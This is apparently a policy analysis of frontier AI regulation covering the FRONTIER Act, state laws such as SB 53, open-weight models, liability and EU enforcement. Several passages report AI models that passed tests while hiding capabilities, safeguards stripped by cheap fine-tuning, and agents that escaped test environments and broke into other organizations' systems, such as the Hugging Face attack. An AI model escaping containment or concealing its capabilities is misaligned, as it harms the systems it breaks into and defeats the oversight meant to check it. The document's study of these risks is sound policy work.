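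Auditors and emergency orders could not replace a license when safety tests are inconclusive. The testers who examined OpenAI's Astra model could not determine whether it was safe. A strict licensing law would have blocked its release until someone established that it was safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release would have gone ahead, because doubt about safety is not a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill should therefore seem a poor substitute for a license to anyone who thinks the most likely catastrophe will come from a model that passed its tests while hiding its capabilities. But people more worried about needless delay will see allowing release despite such doubt as the bill's main advantage.

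The bill could come closer to a license without requiring approval for every model. Congress could require very large developers to get a report from an IVO before releasing a model much more capable than their last one, and could let the under secretary delay the release for a fixed period if the IVO found the safeguards inadequate. This would cover dangers that are serious but not yet imminent, over which the current text gives the government almost no power.

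### Trahan's November revision

Outside audits have unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo says both the large developers and safety advocates support them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even so, the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The Hugging Face attack led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to want to add language on containing AI systems to the bill, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

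In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and displace only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to develop better AI largely without people. Auditors would then have to examine a danger that arises inside the company, possibly long before a release. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

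There are no publicly known changes to the IVOs' immunity, the way developers choose IVOs, or the emergency orders. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce her version in the next one.

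## How are open-weight models treated?

The developer of a *closed* model keeps it on its own servers, so an emergency order can make the company switch it off. Anyone can download, run and change an *open-weight* model, because its developer publishes the weights. Recent examples are Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo. Few open-weight models are open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

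### Why open weights are hard to regulate

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. It can delete them from its own website, but copies will remain on other people's computers and on file-sharing networks.

Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. A closed model usually has filters around it, and the developer can suspend users who misuse it. A downloaded model has neither protection. It still refuses some requests, but a user can remove the refusals by *fine-tuning* the model, or training it further on a small set of examples. In 2023, researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In a 2025 experiment, this protection survived 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but a user could still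 supply the missing facts in a prompt.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with their copies. A San Francisco court could order OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker off ChatGPT because he had an account to block. An open-weight developer has no accounts or chat logs for downloaded copies, and may never learn of an incident that the law requires it to report. Many people modify these models, often under pseudonyms.

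The best open models are harder to run than to download. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top open model on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most people therefore use the largest open models through a cloud company, which can keep logs and add filters. Enforcers could regulate these companies, but the frontier laws mostly don't cover them.

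### What American laws require

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models in the most detail. The bill's final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties. For fine-tuning below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible. It would have had to take reasonable care that copies and other "derivatives" of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to consider in its tests what would happen if someone removed the safeguards.

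The definition of derivatives seems to contain a drafting error. It includes copies fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $200 to remove the model's refusals. The attorney general could still have argued that the original model itself enabled the harm.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, though critics of open release sometimes want a broader duty. The bill instead focused on the decision to release a model. A developer would have struggled to show that publishing the weights was reasonable if it knew that the model could help someone build a weapon and that anyone could cheaply remove its refusals.

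The current state laws are much less demanding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not exempt open weights, and Illinois's SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as closely mirroring them, is not known to do so either. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying," so a developer that publishes weights must also publish a release report. The developer's safety framework must cover the model too, but the framework's security measures have to protect only "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model's weights is not a security failure.

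The state laws impose almost no duties on anyone but a model's original developer. A programmer who does a small fine-tune of someone else's model uses too little computing power to count as a frontier developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law also doesn't count a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on another company's model. The original developer still has to report critical incidents it knows about. If an outsider has modified the model, Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets the developer describe the limits of its knowledge in the report. The New York State Legislature also exempted academic research at the state's accredited universities.

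The revenue threshold may help open-weight developers more than any exemption would, because a startup that gives away its best model may earn less than $500 million a year.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, releasing the weights of an existing model counts as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had offered the model only through its website would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights.

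Emergency orders under the bill would normally cover any version made by changing the model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. They would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloads the weights and works alone is not bound, even though the order covers their copy of the model. The secretary could not issue a second order against that person, because the bill allows orders only against frontier developers.

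The bill could reduce oversight of people who modify models. Its clause restricting state laws defines an AI developer as anyone who "trains" or "owns" a model, with no computing threshold. States therefore could not impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on a small company that fine-tunes dangerous models, even though the bill imposes no such duties on that company itself.

### Europe's partial exemption

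The EU's AI Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to a model with *systemic risk*, which the act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

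The European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as SB 1047's. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this does little once users have their own copies.

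The new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that a person develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who posts a modified model for free, but probably not a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service. A manufacturer that builds free software into a product it sells is liable if the software makes the product defective. It is unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer keeps the training data and code secret.

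### Who answers for a modified model?

In a variation on the water company example, a large developer tests a model with its safeguards in place and publishes the weights. A programmer known only by a pseudonym spends $500 to remove the model's refusals and posts the new version online. An extortionist runs that version on a rented server, and the model stops the water company's pumps. The extortionist has committed a crime under any of these systems and owes damages, but may be penniless or impossible to find.

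| Rules | Does the original developer answer? | Does the programmer answer? |
|---|---|---|
| License before release | Yes, before release; revoking the license leaves existing copies in use | Only if modified versions also need a license |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it took too little care over what others could do to the model | No; the fine-tuning was far too small |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only for its own violation, such as a false statement or a broken promise in its framework | No |
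| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | As under the state laws, with further duties for the largest developers | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk and the developer negligently broke its duties | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Not to the water company; possibly to an injured person if the release was commercial | Not if the programmer acted outside a commercial activity |
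| American negligence and product liability | Possibly | Possibly, if the water company can identify the programmer |

Under the state laws, the developer has probably broken no rule unless its framework promised to test versions without safeguards.

American courts have faced a similar problem when employers altered or removed the safety guards on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design and had no duty to make a safety feature that nobody could get around. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

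A developer would rely on *Robinson*, but the comparison is imperfect because the employer altered one machine in one factory, while the programmer's altered model can spread to thousands of people for free. A warning would not help, since the people who remove a model's refusals usually want them gone. The water company would do better to argue that the developer was careless to publish such a dangerous model when it knew how easily others could change it. No American court is known to have decided such a case.

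### Would strict rules end open release?

Supporters of open models fear that requiring a license would amount to a ban. An agency that strictly applied the burden of proof would ask the developer to show that the model stays safe after others modify it, and nobody can test every possible modification. Broad liability could have the same effect, because the developer would be responsible for the actions of users it cannot monitor, most of whom pay it nothing.

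Much could be lost without open models. They help keep prices down because nearly any cloud company can sell access to them. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that a task in one set of tests cost $2.75 on average with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable system. Without open models, a few companies would have more power over who may use advanced AI and at what price. Governments would also have more power, since an order like the one that took Fable offline in June does not disable a downloaded model.

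Researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally, and security teams can run an open model without sending confidential data to another company. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a farmer's phone. These examples support open release in general, but they are weak evidence against frontier laws because a model that fits on a phone is far below the computing threshold.

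Opponents of an exemption reply that it would give the least oversight to the models that are hardest to control. A developer could escape its safety duties by publishing a model's weights, even though publishing them makes any danger worse. A test has already demonstrated this danger for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

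Companies on both sides of the dispute over open models have money at stake. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pushed for restrictions on Chinese open models, while executives at companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft organized against the restrictions. Nvidia sells chips for running models, whether open or closed. OpenAI told the newspaper that both kinds of model have a role.

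A blanket exemption for open-weight frontier models is hard to defend, because releasing the weights removes protections without removing any dangerous ability. But whether a particular open model needs a license should depend on how much danger its release adds.

### The marginal-risk test

A *marginal-risk* test compares the harm people could do with a new open model to the harm they could already do with existing tools, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. For example, releasing a model that can explain how to make a poison adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions in a library. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used this approach and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. Models have become far more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

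Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with other models. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's own closed o3 model and only slightly better at some biology tasks than existing open models. This is much more useful than testing the version with safeguards, because an attacker would not use that version.

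The added risk from releasing one of the most capable models depends partly on how soon someone else will release an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on the public tests.

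Suppose that unrestricted access to a certain ability would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, and that a Chinese company will release an open model with that ability in 93 days anyway. An American company that publishes its weights today adds about

$1 billion × 93/365 = $255 million.

If an equally capable open model is already available, the American release adds almost no risk. But the calculation assumes that the Chinese company would catch up just as fast if it couldn't learn from the American weights. It also counts every day as equally dangerous, although the first weeks may be the most dangerous because software companies have not yet fixed the flaws a new model can find.

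The test has another weakness if regulators keep updating the baseline. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 10 percent over what is already available, and an agency approves each one because the increase is small. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). Regulators can avoid this by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, but then they may block an American model whose abilities anyone can already get from a Chinese one.

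The laws already contain versions of the test, but they differ on whether a developer can point to what other models already provide. California and New York exclude risks from information that people can find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. SB 1047 excluded information available from any source other than a model it covered or a derivative of one, so a developer could have pointed to smaller models. The FRONTIER Act copies the states' exclusion, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available." A developer could argue that any help an open-weight model already gives is publicly available. If courts agreed, the definition would not cover later releases that gave the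 same help.

### Thresholds, staged release and limits on liability

Computing thresholds protect small open projects, but they may also miss the most capable open models. Many of these use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Amazon Ergo's label in Raschka's model gallery indicates 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Reaching the American threshold would then take

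10^26 / (6 × 55 billion) ≈ 300 trillion tokens,

many times what developers were known to use in 2025. Later training by trial and error adds an unknown amount, so Ergo may still pass the threshold, but it is far from certain. The EU's threshold would take only 30 trillion tokens. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today and cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030. Until then, a law that relies on computing power alone, without also testing abilities, could miss an efficient but dangerous open model.

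*Staged release* is a compromise between closed and open models. The developer first offers a model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights some months later. Defenders can use the delay to repair software. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule suits staged release because it requires a second assessment when the weights come out. That assessment should include versions without safeguards, since months of safe use on a guarded server reveal little about how the model behaves without them. A legislature could also require a minimum delay, but if the delay were longer than a few months, American models would often be behind Chinese ones by the time their weights were released.

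A limit on liability could keep open release affordable. The law could protect a developer that tested its model with the safeguards removed, found little marginal risk and published the results, but it should not protect one that knew of a serious danger and released the weights anyway. Such a rule would reward the kind of test OpenAI ran and do more for safety than a general exemption for free software. It would leave some victims with nobody to sue, as in the water company's case, and a public compensation fund might be the only way to pay them.

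### Can American or European law reach Chinese developers?

On paper, the state laws cover foreign companies. Crowell & Moring points out that they apply to any frontier developer whose models people can use in California, New York or Illinois. An attorney general could sue Moonshot if it met the thresholds and published no safety framework. But the court would need authority over the company, and the state would have to collect the penalty. If the company kept no money or property in the United States, the state would need help from Chinese courts, which are very unlikely to enforce an American penalty. An injured person who sued would face much the same problem.

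The federal government has stronger tools but has hesitated to use them. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After the release of Kimi K3 in July, officials considered imposing sanctions and banning American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. The Decoder reports that they backed off after protests from Silicon Valley. No such ban was known to be in force in early December.

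Putting a Chinese AI company on the Entity List would restrict American access to its models less than it seems, because the list mainly controls what others may supply to a listed firm, such as chips, and not what they download from it. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* nonetheless says that American companies would need a license to access a listed firm's technology. Sanctions go further than the list, but the main sanctions statute exempts information and informational materials, and a court might decide that this exemption covers published weights.

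Regulating the companies that host Chinese models is more promising. The White House discussed an order that would let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures. A cloud company has assets, can keep records and can shut off a customer, which solves several of the problems that open weights create. The rule would reach most ordinary users, because they lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves. It should also apply to American open models, since removing the safeguards from Ergo makes it no safer than Kimi with its safeguards removed.

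Hosting rules can also be too strict. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball warns that scaring off the biggest cloud companies would drive startups "to sketchier providers." Even under strict rules, criminals and foreign governments could rent servers abroad or run smaller models themselves.

The EU has a little more leverage over foreign developers. A company outside the EU that offers a model with systemic risk there must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. If the developer clearly excludes the European market, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product sold there as the model's provider, so the Commission can fine that company. But only the Chinese government, not the EU or the United States, could stop Moonshot from publishing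 weights in Beijing.

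## Should enforcement belong to the states, a national regulator or both?

National governments have more power over foreign developers than states do. American developers already face state laws, and Congress has to decide whether a federal law should override them. Its proposals to do so have narrowed since 2025. The European Union has given a single regulator, the European Commission, the job of enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

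### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the ban would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so it would have applied to laws on hiring software as well as frontier models. Its supporters later offered to shorten it to five years. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

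President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

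Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can override a state law, so an executive order cannot cancel one. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, raised this objection within days of the executive order on behalf of EPIC, the privacy group he leads. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A policy statement does not bind courts, so it would displace a state law only if a judge accepted the agency's theory.

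Federal pressure can still stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper notes that "development" meant anything a developer did or directed before deployment. The line between development and deployment is hard to draw in practice, because a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public may also force them to change how they train the model. *Unpacking the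 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists business software companies among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, among the critics of its preemption clause. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year ban.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, has a narrower ban but no end date. Under section 9, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

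- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification related to that risk; and
- reporting of safety incidents.

States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI systems, set rules for their own agencies' use of AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. According to the Office of Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objects to the lack of an end date.

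On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force "to create a federal floor," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not published the bill's text by the end of November.

### What would remain of SB 53

Section 9 would probably end most of California's SB 53, but the section's wording is ambiguous. "New" obligations could mean duties that a state adds after the federal act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive because it is older, or any duties beyond those in federal law. The second reading is more likely, because the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, and because the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts. However, some judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary.

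On that reading, California could no longer make developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents to the state. Its rules against punishing whistleblowers would probably survive, since they do not concern developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. Their survival matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The duty to follow a published framework is harder to classify. California could argue that following a framework is different from publishing it. A developer would reply that the duty exists only because of the disclosure rule. In the earlier example of the skipped test on industrial control systems, California's case would depend on which argument was right.

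The bill would also leave a gap before federal requirements take effect. If it became law on March 1, 2027, Section 9 would apply at once, but large developers would not have to follow a federal framework or hire a compliance auditor until March 1, 2028. The government would have until August 28, 2027, to open a channel for incident reports. If a developer skipped a promised test in June 2027, perhaps nobody could penalize it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, praised the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready (Capitol Releases).

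The June draft would have replaced SB 53 more openly. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. California could have returned to its own rules after three years unless Congress extended the ban.

Under Trahan's November outline, which California rules remain in force depends on how SB 53 is compared with the July bill. If courts compare them clause by clause, the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace SB 53's 15-day deadline. California's rule on false statements about catastrophic risk should remain, because it punishes careless statements as well as the knowing ones covered by the July bill. If courts instead asked whether SB 53 as a whole was more protective, the outcome would be unpredictable. A good floor clause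 would specify the method of comparison and who applies it.

### What would remain of the suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack should survive every version of federal preemption, because its claims of unfair competition and public nuisance come from general law. The House text of the 2025 moratorium also exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

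The remedy is less secure under the FRONTIER Act. An order to monitor agents and secure test environments falls outside the three barred areas. But if the judge also ordered OpenAI to hire an outside auditor or report future incidents to the state, OpenAI could object that section 9 covers an "order" as well as a law. California would rely on the exception for general law, and OpenAI would answer that the exception doesn't apply because the order targets an AI developer by name. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that courts may grant any remedy that general law allows.

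| Measure | Duration | Effect on SB 53 | Effect on California's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (removed from the budget bill) | Ten years, then five as a compromise | California could not have enforced it, or would have lost federal money by doing so | Probably none |
| Executive Order 14365 | Until a president revokes it | None unless a court strikes SB 53 down | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Three years | A federal version replaces most of it | Probably none |
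| FRONTIER Act, July version | No end date | Ends the disclosure and reporting duties; whistleblower rules probably survive | Claims survive; some remedies open to dispute |
| Trahan's November outline | Not yet known | Stricter parts survive | Probably none |

### How federal and state enforcers would share cases

The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal ones but give states new powers to enforce the federal rules. Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and the auditors' assessments. Those who opted in could sue for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million a day. SB 53 provides for neither an injunction nor a daily penalty. States without a frontier law of their own could also enforce the federal one.

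A state would normally have to notify the US attorney general, who could join the case, before suing. While a federal suit against a developer was pending, no state could sue that developer over the same violations. If a state had sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

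This rule spares a developer from defending two cases over one violation, but it also lets an administration protect a company it favors. Suppose a developer violates its framework for 100 days and California sues for the maximum of $100 million. The US attorney general then sues over the same violation and settles for $2 million. If a court enters the settlement as a final judgment, California's case is probably over. Congress could require a judge to hear the state's objections before approving such a settlement.

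Shared enforcement has worked elsewhere. Trahan's office compares the arrangement to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which lets both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general sue and similarly blocks state suits while a federal one is pending. In 2019 the commission and New York jointly used the act to obtain $170 million from Google and YouTube, of which New York received $34 million.

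More enforcers also raise the chance that a violation leads to a case. Suppose the federal government would pursue 30 percent of violations and five active states would each pursue 10 percent, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent.

In the earlier example, a developer gained $13 million by skipping a test. The penalty would have to exceed about $43 million to cancel that gain if only the federal government enforced the law, but only about $22 million, or 22 days of a continuing violation, if the states enforced it too. In practice, adding the states would help less than this, because all the enforcers would read the same reports and could miss the same violations.

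### Colorado's law and the courts

A company can also challenge a state law as unconstitutional, without waiting for Congress to preempt it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law before its June 30 effective date.

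National Law Review (2026) describes four claims. xAI argued that the act:

- violated the First Amendment by forcing changes to what its chatbot Grok said and by compelling disclosures;
- regulated business outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce too heavily;
- was too vague to follow; and
- denied equal protection by exempting systems used to increase diversity.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, relying only on equal protection. It argued that companies would have to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results.

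No court ruled on the claims, so the case provides almost no evidence of whether they were sound. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed many of the act's safety and testing requirements. The threat of losing in court may have contributed to the change, but Polis had criticized the original act when he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once. The case therefore shows that a lawsuit can add to the pressure on a legislature.

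The same claims would be weaker against the frontier laws. The Justice Department's argument does not apply, because those laws do not deal with discrimination. The argument about interstate commerce was seriously weakened by *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The First Amendment claim is a greater threat to SB 53, because the act makes companies publish their assessments of a disputed risk. A state could answer that such a law mostly requires developers to describe their own practices.

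### The European Commission as a central regulator

In the EU, only the European Commission enforces the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, though national authorities can ask it to act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model's source code. If it finds a problem, it can tell the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

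The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. If the company had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected penalty could be as high as $375 million, far more than the $13 million gain from skipping a test. The Commission can impose the fine itself, and the company must go to the EU's Court of Justice to contest it, whereas a state attorney general has to win in court before a company can be fined.

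The AI Act states the duties of these providers in general terms, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Independent experts drew up a more detailed, voluntary *code of practice*, which the Commission received in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires companies to write a safety framework, evaluate models, protect their weights and report serious incidents. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while others must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta did not. The Commission can consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

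The code lets a regulator update technical expectations without new legislation. But companies helped shape it, and its legal force is indirect. The EU system still covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. CSIS notes that the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, rather than relying only on a computing threshold.

### The first European investigations

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had left test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. These included the attack on Hugging Face and break-ins at three organizations by Anthropic's models, which a testing partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The article also reports that the companies' answers arrived on November 24, and that the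 Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

The Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was officially still assessing the replies, and described the possible fines.

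*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that come from "development," and that duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same month as the attack.

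OpenAI may have a stronger defense based on timing. The attack happened in July, before the Commission could fine these providers, so a fine for the attack itself could look retroactive. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that poor safeguards had continued into August, or that a company had given it misleading answers.

### One rulebook or several?

Supporters of a single national rule usually begin with cost. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises a uniform standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preempting such laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that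 the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of the projected gain is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

We can learn little about frontier laws from that estimate, because only three states have such laws and the laws are nearly identical. A developer can comply with all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. Uniformity would help more if 20 states passed laws with different definitions, or if judges in several states ordered one company to run its tests in incompatible ways.

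Expertise is a better reason for a national regulator. The federal government can test models using classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which no state can do. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million. It makes little sense for 50 states to compete for the few people who can judge a frontier model. But a state that can read a federal assessment does not need its own laboratory to sue over a broken promise, so the need for expertise supports sharing information more than it supports taking states out of enforcement.

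Supporters of state laws answer that states can try different rules and Congress can copy the good ones. The FRONTIER Act takes its safety frameworks largely from California and its compliance audit from Illinois, after the California and New York legislatures had considered outside evaluations and dropped them. But the Act copies these rules before anyone could see whether they worked. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and if the July bill passed in 2027, they might never take place.

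States can also correct a bad definition. SB 53's definition of a critical incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would not cover it either, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. If Congress had written either definition into a law that displaced state rules, every state would have had the same gap until Congress acted again. A federal floor would let a state adopt a broader definition without waiting for Congress.

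California has also moved faster than Europe so far. Bonta sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the attack, while the Commission had not opened a formal case by early December. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission gained its powers only in August and California drafted its complaint without most of the facts. The Commission can fine a company that gives it false or incomplete information, so it may get better evidence than Bonta got from his subpoenas.

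The strongest reason to keep the states involved is that a national regulator may do nothing. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If the Commerce Department never licensed an auditor under the July bill, no state could require such an assessment instead. Europe has a similar weakness. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and if the Commission dropped a case because of trade threats, no national authority could take it over.

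A federal minimum standard that states can help enforce would keep most of the benefits of both systems. It would apply basic duties in every state and let states act when the federal government does not. Developers would still have to follow stricter state rules, but there are few developers and they can afford to comply. Industry probably would not make concessions in exchange for a law that left those rules in place.

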